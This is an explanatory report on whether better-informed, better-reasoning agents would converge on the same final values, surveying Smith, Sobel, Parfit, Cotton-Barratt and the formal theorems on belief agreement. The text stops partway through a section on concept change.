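# Would more knowledge and intelligence lead agents to share the same values?

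## What would it mean for agents to share values?

Moral convergence is the idea that agents who knew more and reasoned better would come to agree about what matters. Whether they would is a question in metaethics, the branch of philosophy about what moral claims mean, whether any are true and how anyone could find out. In this literature, an agent is anything that has aims and acts on them, including people, imagined aliens and perhaps some machines.

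The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) begins with a passage from the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who observed that one person thinks bad what another thinks good and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. Modern writers often ask the narrower question of how much disagreement would remain if everybody had the facts and nobody reasoned badly. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), thought there was some reason for confidence that fully rational agents would end up wanting the same things. Sobel, in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999), replied that Smith had not justified that confidence. To make this case, Sobel first had to work out what "wanting the same things" could mean.

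### Facts and values in one dispute

One example is voluntary euthanasia, in which someone, usually a doctor, ends the life of a competent patient who has asked to die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voluntary Euthanasia*, the moral case for it rests on two values, respect for the patient's own choices and concern for the patient's well-being. The case against it is more mixed. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *Eight Reasons Why We Must Not Legalise ‘Assisted Dying’* separates reasons inherent in the practice from reasons that concern circumstances and consequences, and grants that someone who accepted assisted dying in principle might still oppose it under present conditions. Keown, in *Voluntary Euthanasia & Physician-assisted Suicide*, gives a reason of each kind. He holds that every patient has a life worth living, so suffering calls for care and never for killing.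 He also argues, for people who reject that view, that legal euthanasia leads down a slippery slope.

Whether the slippery slope exists is largely a factual matter. Regular national studies in the Netherlands since 1991 have found no evidence of one. About 60 per cent of the assisted deaths they examined were clearly voluntary. Most of the others involved patients who were no longer competent, and in the great majority of those cases doctors had consulted the close family first. Critics such as Keown think the Dutch record does show a slope, but both sides know roughly what sort of evidence would count.

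Suppose everyone came to agree that there was no slippery slope. Opponents who had worried only about the slope would have no objection left, but those who think it is always wrong for a doctor to kill a patient intentionally would still object. Likewise, if the slope turned out to be real, a supporter might stop supporting the law but still think that a patient who asks to die and the doctor who helps do nothing wrong.

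Charles Stevenson, a mid-twentieth-century American philosopher, built a theory of ethics on this separation. He distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives several of his examples. In one, John agrees with his mother about the dangers of football, which worry her, but wants to play anyway. In another, two medical researchers agree that each of two treatments may cure a different disease, but there is only enough money to develop one. They can share every relevant belief and still want to spend the money differently. Stevenson thought that nearly all moral disputes involve both kinds of disagreement, as a wage dispute does when the union and the company disagree about the cost of living as well as about who should get the money.

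The two parts are not always clearly separate. Some people who hold life inviolable deny that a patient could ever be better off dead. This looks like a claim about consequences, but it is hard to see what medical data would change their minds.

### The basic terms

A *final value* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental value* is something it wants because it leads to something else it wants. Agents with different final values can share instrumental ones. For example, hedonists think that only pleasure makes a life go well, while preference theorists think that a life goes well when the person's preferences are met. Both want people to be healthy, but neither thinks health is good in itself. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, warns that much of today's agreement is about instrumental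 goods and may not last once people can pursue their final values directly. The hedonist's ideal life might then be uniform bliss with almost no preferences, which preference theorists would consider a poor life.

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. On this view, "Nigel ought to keep his promise" reports a fact, much as "Nyx is a black cat" does (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Realism*, 2005). Some philosophers use the term more loosely and don't require independence. This report includes it because it is what Dancy has in mind in *Moral realism* (2011) when he remarks that people cannot make actions right by agreeing that they are right, any more than they can make bombs safe by agreeing that they are safe.

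*Moral anti-realism* is the denial of moral realism, and it takes several forms. Non-cognitivists think that moral claims express attitudes and don't try to report facts. Error theorists think that moral claims try to report facts but never do, like claims about astrological forces. Relativists think that moral claims can be true, but only relative to somebody's standards.

*Motivational internalism* is the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it, and *externalism* denies this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes Jones, who is picketing an abortion clinic when a friend persuades her that abortion is permissible. Most people would expect her to stop picketing. An internalist says that this change in motivation is part of changing one's moral judgment. An externalist attributes it to a further desire, perhaps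 to do whatever is right, which Jones happens to have and somebody else might lack. Neither view claims that moral motivation always outweighs other motives.

An *idealisation* is a specified improvement of an agent. Smith's version builds on Bernard Williams's and has three conditions: the agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes imagining the options properly, choosing means that will work and making vague aims specific (Williams's example is deciding what would make an evening entertaining). Smith adds that the agent must not be depressed or apathetic, and must care whether its desires are coherent and have some justification. The standard is high. Someone who leaves a building because the fire alarm rang behaves sensibly even if there is no fire, but she is not fully rational in Smith's sense, because she falsely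 believed there was one.

An idealisation must also not assume that agents will converge. Anyone can guarantee convergence by counting agents as fully rational only if they reach the approved conclusions. Sobel notes that Smith's claim is interesting because Smith does not do this. His conditions describe a procedure and do not require an agent to end up with any particular desire.

A *radical disagreement* is a moral disagreement that would remain under ideal conditions of inquiry. Two people would have one if they had read all the same studies on euthanasia and made no errors in reasoning, but still disagreed about whether a patient's request can justify killing. It is hard to say how many actual disputes are like that, partly because philosophers don't agree on what counts as an error. For example, many think emotion distorts moral judgment, while others think it sometimes helps people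 see what matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disagreement suggests that this makes confident estimates premature.

### What agents could agree on

Agents sometimes agree about particular cases without sharing the values behind their verdicts. Two supporters of euthanasia may approve of what the same doctor did for the same patient, one because the patient asked for it and the other because death was in her interests. They may well disagree about a patient who cannot ask and never left instructions. They put different values first, and this difference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on euthanasia, has nothing to do with logical skill.

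Agents who share moral beliefs agree about particular cases and accept the same general claims about what is right and why. But they may not want the same things. If externalism is true, two people can both believe they have a duty to give to famine relief even though only one of them gives. If non-cognitivism is true, people who share moral convictions also share attitudes, because a moral conviction is already something like a desire.

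Forethought asks for three things: that most people with power reach the same moral view, that the view is correct, and that it moves them to act. Any one of these can be missing while the others hold. A few people might find the correct view and act on it while the majority does neither, a whole society might accept the correct view but not act on it, or a whole society might agree on a mistaken view and act on that.

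Smith's claim is about desires, and Sobel first distinguishes it from a claim about reasons. Fully rational agents might agree on every statement of the form "this person has a reason to do this in these circumstances". Suppose they all accepted that each person has reason to do whatever would satisfy the desires that person would have after proper deliberation. They would then agree that the miser has reason to hoard and the philanthropist has reason to give, but they could still want entirely different things themselves. Agreement about each agent's reasons is therefore compatible with any amount of difference in final values.

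Desires also differ in whom they are for. If two people both want the first of them to have the larger slice of cake, they want the same state of the world. If each wants the larger slice for himself, their desires have the same content when described in the first person ("that I get the larger slice"), but only one of them can have what he wants. Philosophers call this self-directed content *de se*, and it is the kind of sameness Smith has in mind. Sobel's simplest example is a world in which every fully rational agent desires only its own pleasure. Those agents would agree completely about what kind of thing is desirable, but they could still fight over the cake.

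Desires can also match at different levels of detail. Two people might share only a wish to hear some music, or they might both want to hear the Rolling Stones' *Exile on Main Street* at high volume. Sobel calls the shared object thin in the first case and thick in the second. Rational agents can probably always be found to share some thin desire. Perhaps they all want to avoid mistakes, or to live a good life. But we can infer very little from this about what any of them will do, and it is not moral agreement. Thick agreement among all rational agents would be very surprising, and it might bring moral agreement with it.

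A defender of convergence could explain away any apparent disagreement by describing what the parties want in vaguer terms until the descriptions match. To prevent this, we have to fix the level of detail beforehand, and it has to be finer than one might think. Forethought imagines two people who both come to accept classical utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. They would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what sorts of brain or machine produce it most efficiently. Some of these questions are factual, but the question of which experiences are best is not obviously one of them, and two utilitarians who answered it differently could want very different futures.

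### Which agents, and how many values

Claims about convergence differ in scope. The narrowest covers all humans, who share a biology and much of their history. A wider claim covers all evolved social beings, since creatures whose ancestors had to live in groups may have ended up with similar starting points. The widest covers all possible rational agents, wherever they start from. Smith needs the widest claim because, as Sobel explains, if agreement among actual humans were enough, people could make themselves right by killing those who disagreed.

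Surveys and history can support the claim that humans would come to share values, but they provide little evidence about minds with very different starting points. A single possible agent that met every condition of the idealisation and kept its odd values would refute the claim that all possible agents would come to share values, but not the claim about humans.

Claims that rational agents would converge also differ in whether the agents would come to share some, most or all of their final values. Smith claims they would share all of them, and Sobel points out that this includes more than moral values. For example, a person may be determined to dress well, and want to keep doing so even if she stops caring how she looks, without thinking that people who don't bother are immoral or irrational. A defender of full convergence would have to show either that rational agents wouldn't have personal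 ideals like hers or that reason requires everyone to have them.

Agreement on most values, a weaker form of sharing values, might matter less than it sounds. Forethought describes two moral views, each with a list of improvements to the world in order of priority. Curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty are near the top of both lists. The lists diverge further down, and at some point the best future by one list may rule out the best future by the other.

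From here on, the *convergence claim* is that agents with full information and sound reasoning would come to hold the same final values. Unless qualified, it covers all possible rational agents and all of their final values, described specifically enough to guide what they do. Weaker versions cover fewer agents or fewer values. Preferences such as chocolate over vanilla are an awkward case and need separate treatment.

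Agents can compromise without sharing values. Forethought gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about littering. Bob agrees to start recycling if Annie stops dropping litter, and both think the world is better for it. Neither has changed what they want for its own sake, although someone who saw only their behaviour might think they had. If Annie went back to littering, Bob would have no reason to keep recycling. Similarly, two civilisations could divide the galaxies between them and each build its own idea of a good world without their values converging.

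Values can also become alike through *arational convergence*, in which good reasons play little part. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the United States government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Their change of mind seems real, but it is poor evidence about which values people would hold if they had full information and reasoned well.

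### Truth without agreement, and agreement without truth

Realism and the convergence claim could each be true without the other, though many people assume that they are either both true or both false.

Even if there are moral truths, some minds might never find them, however long they looked. Inferring agreement from the existence of a truth requires a further premise, which the philosopher David Wiggins put this way: "If X is true, then X will under favourable circumstances command convergence". Most realists want to accept something like this premise, since moral facts that nobody could discover would be of little use to anyone. But they can accept a modest version, which says only that people in good conditions can know some moral facts, and stay agnostic about the rest, a position that falls well short of implying universal agreement.

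Other minds might discover moral truths and not be motivated by them. J. L. Mackie, an error theorist, thought that objective values would have to work like Plato's Form of the Good, so that merely knowing them would make a person pursue them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on motivation reports that contemporary philosophers have uniformly rejected the idea that a grasp of morality must override every other motive. A realist need not think that moral facts move everyone who grasps them. The question of whether moral beliefs motivate at all is important for artificial agents. Forethought even suggests that realism makes shared moral beliefs more likely but makes people less likely to act on them, because the correct morality may require things that hardly anyone already wanted to do.

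Agents could just as well agree about values without being right. Williams allowed that human beings might well converge in their ethical outlook, but he argued that it would be wrong to explain this by saying that they had been guided by how things are, as one might explain agreement in physics. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* takes up this doubt and lists other possible causes of agreement, including skilful rhetoric and the fear of standing out.

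Some philosophers do tie the two claims together. Smith holds that claims about what people have reason to do can be true only if fully rational agents would converge. Sobel finds this hard to believe, since it implies that nobody has a reason to avoid pain unless all rational agents would want the same things. Hassan discusses a related principle, which he calls the "Convergence Thesis" and says many philosophers accept. It holds that if some moral disagreements would persist among rational and fully informed people, then moral realism is false. Despite its name, the principle does not say that anyone will converge. An anti-realist can accept it and expect disagreement to last forever, but a realist who accepts it has to show that argument would eventually resolve most moral disputes.

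## Why expect better-informed agents to agree?

A realist who thinks moral truth requires eventual agreement has to give a reason to expect that agreement. Philosophers have offered several. These reasons differ in which agents they cover and in what those agents would come to share.

### Disagreement caused by error

The most common argument starts from the causes of present disputes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disagreement collects several versions of it. Richard Boyd points out that moral disputes often rest on disputes about non-moral facts, as when people disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about its effects. Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau add that self-interest makes people resist moral views that condemn what they want to do, which may be why people disagree more in ethics than in subjects where they have less at stake. David Brink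 stresses that most people reflect too little and rarely try to fit their principles and judgments about cases into one coherent view. Bias, prejudice and a weak imagination can also keep people from agreeing.

Scientists tend to agree once they have better evidence and have corrected their mistakes. If moral disputes also arise from poor evidence and mistakes, agents who were better informed and reasoned without error should agree about morality too.

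Some disputes about values may be only apparent. One society accepts polygamy and another condemns it, but each may be judging only its own case. If the two societies live under different conditions, both could be applying the same principle. J. L. Mackie, the error theorist, noticed this possibility but didn't think it explained much.

Errors are easy to find behind some moral disputes, but the argument works only if they lie behind nearly all of them and if correcting the errors would end the disputes. A landlord's income may well bias him against rent control, but he might also believe that owners have a right to set their own prices, and he could still believe that after selling his buildings.

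Errors can also produce agreement. In a village where everyone believes God forbids lending at interest, nobody argues about moneylending. If the villagers lose that belief, some may decide that lending is fine and others that it exploits the poor. A defender of convergence therefore has to show that errors divide people more than they unite them, which takes more than a list of errors that divide people.

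People can also disagree about what counts as an error. Suppose a mother pays for her daughter's piano lessons with money that could have protected several strangers' children from malaria. A strict impartialist may say that she is biased. The mother will probably say that she loves her daughter and that there is nothing to correct. If the idealisation removes her preference for her daughter, the two will agree, but only because it was defined using the impartialist's view of what counts as an error.

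The error argument is therefore better for defending moral realism than for predicting agreement. It shows that an anti-realist can't infer that much moral disagreement is radical just because there is so much of it, but it doesn't show how much would remain once errors were corrected. It also gives little reason to expect agreement between agents who start with different final values and make no mistakes.

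Disagreement among moral philosophers is harder to reconcile with the argument than disagreement among the general public, because philosophers have the time and training to reflect, and they know one another's arguments. Utilitarians and Kantians still disagree about what makes an act right, and egalitarians and libertarians still disagree about what justice requires.

### Parfit's Convergence Claim

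Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, thought it was too early to draw conclusions from this. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that religious belief had prevented the free development of moral reasoning, and that non-religious ethics was still at a very early stage. In the passage Sobel quotes, Parfit says only that we cannot yet predict whether everyone will reach agreement, as in mathematics. Sobel points out that much past moral agreement also depended on religious authority, so history is a poor guide to what secular reasoners will do.

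In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit went further and predicted agreement. He had become worried about disagreement because he was an intuitionist. He thought people can recognise some moral truths by careful reflection, and that neither observation nor the definitions of words could replace this. If other people reflected just as carefully and reached opposite conclusions, he thought it would be hard to believe that only one side could recognise these truths.

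Baumann (2021), in *In Search of the Trinity*, connects this worry to Parfit's demanding view of disagreement between equals. Suppose someone has the same evidence as you, has been as reliable as you in other cases and is no more likely to have been misled. Parfit thought that if she rejects your belief, and you have no reason to think you are the one who is right, you cannot rationally keep it. Many philosophers would say you should only become less confident.

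Parfit's answer to the threat was his Convergence Claim. A set of seminar notes on the relevant chapter, *(outline for presentation, Nov. 5)* (2013), gives its conditions. People would have similar normative beliefs, which are beliefs about what there is reason to do or think, if all of them

- knew the relevant non-normative facts,
- used the same normative concepts,
- understood the relevant arguments and reflected on them carefully, and
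- were free from distorting influences.

"Similar" allows for some human fallibility, so the claim is that nearly everyone's beliefs would be similar enough. Parfit meant it as an empirical prediction about beliefs, which could turn out to be false. If externalism is true, people could have similar beliefs and still have different final values.

Parfit supported the prediction with a long list of causes of moral disagreement, including the errors already described and others such as refusing to admit a mistake for fear of losing face. Some disputes arise because people use words differently. When Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, wrote that a person ought to give up her life to save several strangers, he meant that she would have most reason to do so from an impartial point of view. Someone who denies that she "ought" to do it may be talking about what she has most reason to do from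 her own point of view, and they could both be right.

In other disputes on the list, both sides expect too exact an answer. Wrongness may come in degrees, though people often assume that an act must be either wrong or not wrong. Some comparisons of value may be imprecise, so that neither of two things is better but they are not exactly equal. And some questions may have no answer, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. Parfit thought this might be the case for some questions about early abortion and about how much of their income people must give to the poor.

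Well-informed people could agree that such a question has no answer, and this would count as agreement in belief, but they would still have to decide what to do. A couple who agree that there is no exact right amount to give to charity can still quarrel about how much to give, because they care about different things.

Parfit also gave examples of claims he thought people already agreed on, such as that suffering is bad for the sufferer and that undeserved suffering is bad. He thought that philosophers who seem to deny these claims do not really disagree. Kant, for example, said that physical pain is not bad, but on Parfit's reading he meant only that it is not morally bad. The seminar notes suggest that this agreement may be too easy to reach. If "suffering" already means having very bad experiences, nobody who understands the word could deny that suffering is bad for the sufferer. People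 can also accept that undeserved suffering is bad and still disagree about what anyone deserves.

The fourth condition, that no one is affected by a distorting influence, is the most problematic. An idealisation must not assume agreement, so "distorting influence" has to describe only how people form their beliefs. But Parfit counts being too committed to one's own beliefs as a distortion. Religious believers often see steadfast commitment as part of faith, and many would not accept that losing it would improve their judgment.

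Critics have also asked why it should matter whether the people who disagree with us exist. A merely possible person who met all four conditions and rejected our moral beliefs seems to raise the same question about why we should trust ourselves. *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), a discussion on a philosophy blog, quotes Parfit's reply that the mere possibility "would be a much weaker challenge" than deep actual disagreement. A contributor complains that he only asserts this. Parfit's reply has some merit, though, because a real person who thinks carefully and disagrees is evidence that careful thought doesn't reliably lead people to the same conclusions, whereas a philosopher who invents such a person has only stipulated that she disagrees. This defence works for a prediction about actual people, but it doesn't help the convergence claim in its widest form, which a single possible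 exception would refute.

### Do the best moral theories agree?

Parfit also tried to show that the disagreement among philosophers is smaller than it looks. He took three traditions in ethics and searched for the best version of each, whether or not its founders would have recognised it. In these versions,

- Kantianism tells people to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws,
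- rule consequentialism tells them to follow the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best, and
- contractualism, which Parfit took from T. M. Scanlon, tells them to follow the principles that no one could reasonably reject.

He then argued that these are the same principles. Parfit thought that everyone has reasons to want the impartially best outcome, and that no other reasons decisively outweigh them. So everyone could rationally will the principles that would make things go best. He argued that these are the only principles everyone could rationally will, so Kantianism leads to rule consequentialism. He also thought it very likely that nobody could reasonably reject these principles, in which case contractualism would support them too.

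Parfit called the combined view the Triple Theory, which holds that an act is wrong if and only if some principle that passes all three tests disallows it. He wrote that Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists "are climbing the same mountain on different sides".

If this is right, the error argument is more plausible. Philosophers seemed to be the people who still disagreed after careful reflection, but their best theories would turn out to have agreed all along about which acts are wrong.

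Parfit's argument depends heavily on its premise about reasons. He has to say that a man could rationally will the principles that would make things go best, even if they required him to give up most of what he owns. Many people would reply that the man's own life and family give him stronger reasons to refuse. Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, also reports that members of all three traditions have complained that Parfit misrepresents them. Scanlon objects that Parfit reverses Kant's order of explanation. Kant starts from what rationality requires and works out what reasons people have, while Parfit starts from reasons and uses them to say what people can rationally will.

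Parfit's selection is also narrow. It leaves out act consequentialism, the view that people should do whatever has the best results in each case, even if this means breaking a rule that it would be best for everyone to accept. It omits religious ethics and the libertarian theories of justice that egalitarians oppose.

Baumann grants the whole argument but replies that the three theories could agree about which acts are wrong and still disagree about why. For example, all three might forbid a doctor to kill one patient and use his organs to save five others. The rule consequentialist would say that things would go badly if people accepted a principle that allowed this, perhaps because patients would be afraid of hospitals. The Kantian would say that not everyone could rationally will such a principle, and the contractualist would say that the patient could reasonably reject it. These explanations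 compete, and Baumann thinks the main purpose of a moral theory is to explain why acts are wrong.

He compares this with a problem in the philosophy of science. Two physical theories might fit all possible evidence equally well and still contradict each other about what the world is like. Some philosophers conclude that we would then have no grounds for believing either. Similarly, if three moral theories give the same verdict in every case, we cannot use their verdicts to tell which is true. That is awkward for someone who set out to defend moral truth.

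Parfit could answer that only one theory is left at the end, the Triple Theory. He suggests that it describes a single higher-level property that makes acts wrong. Baumann replies in his later paper that this gives up on reconciling the three traditions. To accept the Triple Theory, a Kantian has to give up her own account of why acts are wrong, and so do followers of the other two traditions.

This is a smaller problem for someone who only cares about what people do. If the theories agreed in every possible case, their supporters would never disagree about what to forbid. But most of what people want is neither required nor forbidden. Two people could accept every one of Parfit's principles and still want very different futures, as long as neither future involved wronging anyone.

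### Reasons that depend on agreement

Smith's argument in *The Moral Problem*, as Dalsotto (2018) explains it in *Is Convergence in Desires Possible?*, begins with what it means to have a reason. If an act is right, there is a reason to do it. To find out what you have reason to do, you should ask for advice from someone better placed than you who knows you well, and the best such adviser would be a fully rational version of yourself. So you have a reason to do something if your fully rational self would want you to do it.

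Smith's conditions of full rationality cover desires as well as beliefs, and *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) explains the conditions on desires in more detail. How strongly an agent wants a means should match how strongly she wants the end and how confident she is that the means will work. If vividly imagining some outcome pleases her, she should be disposed to bring it about. Her final values should be fairly general and form a coherent, unified set.

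People with very different final values could meet all these requirements, so Smith added the condition that a reason to act exists only if all fully rational agents would want the act done in those circumstances.

This doesn't mean everyone must do the same thing. In one of Smith's examples, you are on a beach while two strangers drown to your right and your child drowns to your left. You swim left. I have no child in the water, so I would probably swim right and save two people. We can still agree, because I can accept that anyone whose child was on the left would have a reason to swim left.

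The first of Smith's two arguments for the further condition is that when you say there is a reason to do something and I deny it, we seem to contradict each other, just as we would if we disagreed about whether one statement follows from another. If all reasons were relative to each person's desires, you might be talking about your reasons while I was talking about mine. Sobel replies that we can easily be talking about the same person's reasons. What Mary would want after deliberating properly is a matter of fact, like what red wine does to the body, and people can disagree about it even if her reasons depend entirely on her desires.

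The second argument is about arbitrariness. Suppose a philanthropist learns that if he had started with a miser's desires, perfect deliberation would have left him a miser. His reason to give would then depend on the desires he happened to start with. Smith thought this was entirely arbitrary, and that a consideration tends to lose its authority once we see it is arbitrary.

Sobel thinks this could mean two things. If Smith means that people cannot take their own desires seriously once they see them in this way, he is wrong, because many people sincerely believe that their reasons come from their own contingent desires and still act on them. If he means that people are not justified in taking those desires seriously, he has assumed what he needed to prove. Sobel sees nothing wrong with the idea that his own projects, which he could rationally have done without, give reasons only to him.

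Sobel's objection about pain shows how demanding Smith's condition is. Suppose a woman who deliberates perfectly wants to avoid pain, then discovers that other fully rational agents have ended up with different desires. On Smith's account, she has no reason to avoid pain or to do anything else. Sobel suggests a weaker version, in which each reason depends only on agreement about the act it concerns. Disagreement about how to dress would then not affect her reason to avoid pain. But she would still lose that reason if one possible rational agent didn't mind being in pain, which is also hard to believe.

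Someone could use Smith's account to argue for convergence. People have reasons, and they have reasons only if fully rational agents would agree, so fully rational agents would agree. But most of us are much surer that we have a reason to avoid pain than that reasons require universal agreement. If agreement turned out to be unlikely, it would be better to give up Smith's condition than to accept that nobody has a reason to do anything. The philosopher Richard Joyce argues that Smith's account does lead to that conclusion.

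So Smith needed separate grounds for expecting agreement, and he found them mainly in the history of moral argument. Dalsotto uses a thought experiment from David Enoch to show why history may not be enough. Suppose people were asked to pick a whole number and everyone picked seven. We would want to know why, and we might guess that something in the human brain favours seven. But if every possible person picked seven, facts about human brains couldn't explain it, and we would suspect that seven was in some way the correct answer.

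Smith couldn't say the equivalent about desires, because he thought that what is desirable depends on what fully rational agents would want. Dalsotto suggests that he add a standard of correctness, such as Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on principles they could will as universal laws. If being rational included following this standard, we would expect fully rational agents to agree. But the standard alone would then explain their agreement, and anyone who doubted that rational agents would converge would also doubt that reason requires the standard.

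Smith now says that the answer he gave in this part of the book was wrong and that the route he took leads to a "dead end". He still thinks that morality applies to every reflective agent, but he now tries to derive this from what it is to be an agent.

### Agreement without moral facts

All of these arguments come from philosophers defending objective moral truth. Owen Cotton-Barratt argues in *Moral ~realism* that agreement is likely even if there is no such truth. He published the piece on 15 March 2024, according to *Draft Amnesty Week (2024)*, an index of unfinished posts shared that week on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

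Cotton-Barratt's "convergent morality thesis" holds that a non-tiny fraction of possible minds, after learning more and reflecting for longer, would want approximately the same things, and that these are the things we would end up thinking good. This is much weaker than a claim about all possible agents. He put the thesis's probability at about 75%, up from 60% in a draft he wrote two years earlier, but said the figure was not robust.

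Part of his evidence is how reflection seems to work in people. People often find arguments that would have persuaded their earlier selves. When clever people have thought about a question for a long time, he would sooner move towards their views than expect them to move towards his. If he had to hand someone control of the universe, he would care mostly about whether they would try hard to work out what is right, and less about their current moral views. These intuitions are stronger for ethics than for aesthetics, and stronger for people from cultures like his own.

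He suggests two causes, the demands of living in a society and a shared evolutionary background. In his example, one society cares above all about making paperclips and another about making staples. Both would probably forbid stealing, since a society that allowed it would produce less of whatever it wanted. But this shows only that they would share an instrumental value, and they would still disagree about whether to fill the world with paperclips or staples.

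Cotton-Barratt recognizes this difficulty and asks whether human morality is similar. He thinks much of it developed because it helped people have more descendants, but that people who reflect on their values have moved beyond this aim. He sees three possible outcomes if this is true.

| Where human reflection leads | His probability |
|---|---|
| Each person ends up with significantly different values | 40% |
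| Many people end up with the same values, but other kinds of mind do not share them | 15% |
| People end up with values that some alien minds would share too | 45% |

He thinks the middle outcome is the least likely because it is the most complicated. It requires human minds to be similar enough to agree and to have something special that other minds lack.

These figures are hard to reconcile with his 75%, since only the last outcome clearly supports the thesis and he gives it 45%. Much of the difference seems to come from a second route to agreement, in which minds that may never meet work out what the others would do and settle on a grand bargain. A commenter objected that this is a compromise between agents who have failed to converge, since agents who had converged would have nothing to trade. The commenter seems right, at least about final values, which the bargain need not change,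 just as Annie and Bob's bargain didn't change theirs. Cotton-Barratt replied that he wasn't sure there was a clear line between convergence and trade.

Another commenter supported him with examples from biology. Birds, bats and insects evolved wings separately, and octopuses and vertebrates both have camera-like eyes. But wings and eyes solve problems that many animals share. These examples make it more plausible that distant societies would develop similar rules against theft, but they aren't evidence about whether those societies would want the same things for their own sake.

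Other comments dealt with his evidence about people. One commenter granted that humans share some moral assumptions and a way of making progress, but doubted that they share enough to converge. The commenter also said that the overlap could be explained by conformism, which can lead people to agree without reasoning. In that case, we should not expect to agree with a society we have never had contact with.

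## Does sound reasoning by itself fix what an agent wants?

Cotton-Barratt based the case for agreement on human psychology and the demands of living in a society. If reasoning alone led agents to the same final values, it would do so even for agents that had no human psychology and didn't live in a society. The mathematical theory of rational choice covers such agents, and it treats what they believe very differently from what they want.

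### Probabilities and utilities

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, represents an agent with two sets of numbers. Probabilities measure how likely the agent thinks each outcome is, and utilities measure how much it wants each outcome. To evaluate an act, the agent multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by its utility and adds up the results:

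expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

A rational agent chooses the act with the highest total.

Suppose Ines and Karl sit on a council that has to decide whether to build a bridge. The bridge would save the villagers an hour's walk, but it might wipe out the last colony of a rare frog. Without it, the frogs are safe. Ines cares mainly about the villagers, while Karl cares a great deal about the frogs for their own sake.

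| Outcome | Utility for Ines | Utility for Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge, and the frogs survive | 10 | 10 |
| Bridge, and the frogs die out | 8 | 0 |
| No bridge, and the frogs survive | 0 | 9 |

At first Ines puts the risk to the frogs at 10 per cent and Karl puts it at 60 per cent. They pay for a good survey, read it together and both settle on 30 per cent. For Ines, building is now worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, and not building is worth 0. For Karl, building is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and not building is worth 9. Ines therefore votes to build and Karl votes against it, even though they agree about the risk.

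The survey did affect Karl's vote, since at a 60 per cent risk building was worth only 4 to him. If it had put the risk at 5 per cent, building would have been worth 9.5 and he would have voted with Ines. But his utilities would not have changed, and the two would probably have disagreed again over the next plan that threatened the frogs.

The theory puts some limits on preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and who will pay a penny for each swap, can lose any amount of money and end up with the drink she started with. But these limits concern only how preferences fit together. An agent who wanted as much pain in the world as possible could obey all of them. David Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell cites this remark to illustrate the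 purest form of the view that reason cannot criticise final values.

### What shared evidence can do

Two theorems give precise conditions under which evidence brings beliefs together. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the earlier one in 1962. Suppose two people watch the same endless series of events and revise their probabilities by the standard rule of conditioning on what they observe. Suppose also that they agree from the start about which events have no chance of happening. Then each should be certain that their predictions about the rest of the series will eventually become arbitrarily close.

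For example, Anna treats a bent coin as if she had already seen it land heads once and tails once, so she puts the chance of heads at 50 per cent. Ben treats it as if he had seen eight heads and two tails, so he puts the chance at 80 per cent. They then watch 1,000 tosses, and 600 are heads. Anna's estimate is now 601/1002 and Ben's is 608/1010, both about 60 per cent. But if Ben had been certain from the start that the coin would land heads exactly 80 per cent of the time in the long run, no number of tosses would have changed his mind.

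Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem covers people who have seen different things. It assumes that they started with the same probabilities, revised them by the same rule, and have common knowledge of their current estimates, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. Aumann proved that their estimates must then be equal. Each person's estimate is evidence about what she has seen, so if two people announce their estimates in turn and revise them each time, they will eventually announce the same number, at least when there are only finitely many things they might have learned.

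Two people who agree after sharing their probability estimates may still miss the truth. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, each person sees a different one, and the question is whether the coins match. Each person says 50 per cent, and neither learns anything from the other's estimate. They agree, but they could have known the answer for certain if they had told each other what they saw.

These assumptions are hard to meet, and agents with very different origins might well start with different probabilities. But even if Ines and Karl met all of them, neither would have to change any utilities. There is a rule for revising probabilities in light of new evidence, but expected utility theory has no similar rule for revising final values. Evidence can change how much Karl wants a bridge, because he wants bridges for what they lead to, but nothing in the survey bears on how much a species of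 frog is worth compared with an hour of walking.

A moral realist could reply that agents also have beliefs about moral claims. Perhaps Karl is 90 per cent confident that the survival of a species matters for its own sake, and Ines is only 20 per cent confident. The merging theorem would help them only if the truth of this claim affected what they could observe together, and it is hard to see how it could. Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, says that two people could agree on all the facts of science and still disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. The one who was wrong need not have made a mistake in logic or misunderstood any concept. Gibbard asks what, other than a power of intuition, could then give anyone moral knowledge. Even if such a power led Ines and Karl to the same moral beliefs, externalists would say that they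 could still want different things.

### When knowledge changes the goal itself

The formal picture assumes that an agent can describe outcomes in the same terms before and after it learns something, which isn't always true. In *Science-informed normativity*, Ngo asks what happens to people's values when they replace the concepts they used to state those values. People once explained disease by curses and now explain it by bacteria. He expects more changes like this, including to some of the concepts people use to say what they care about.

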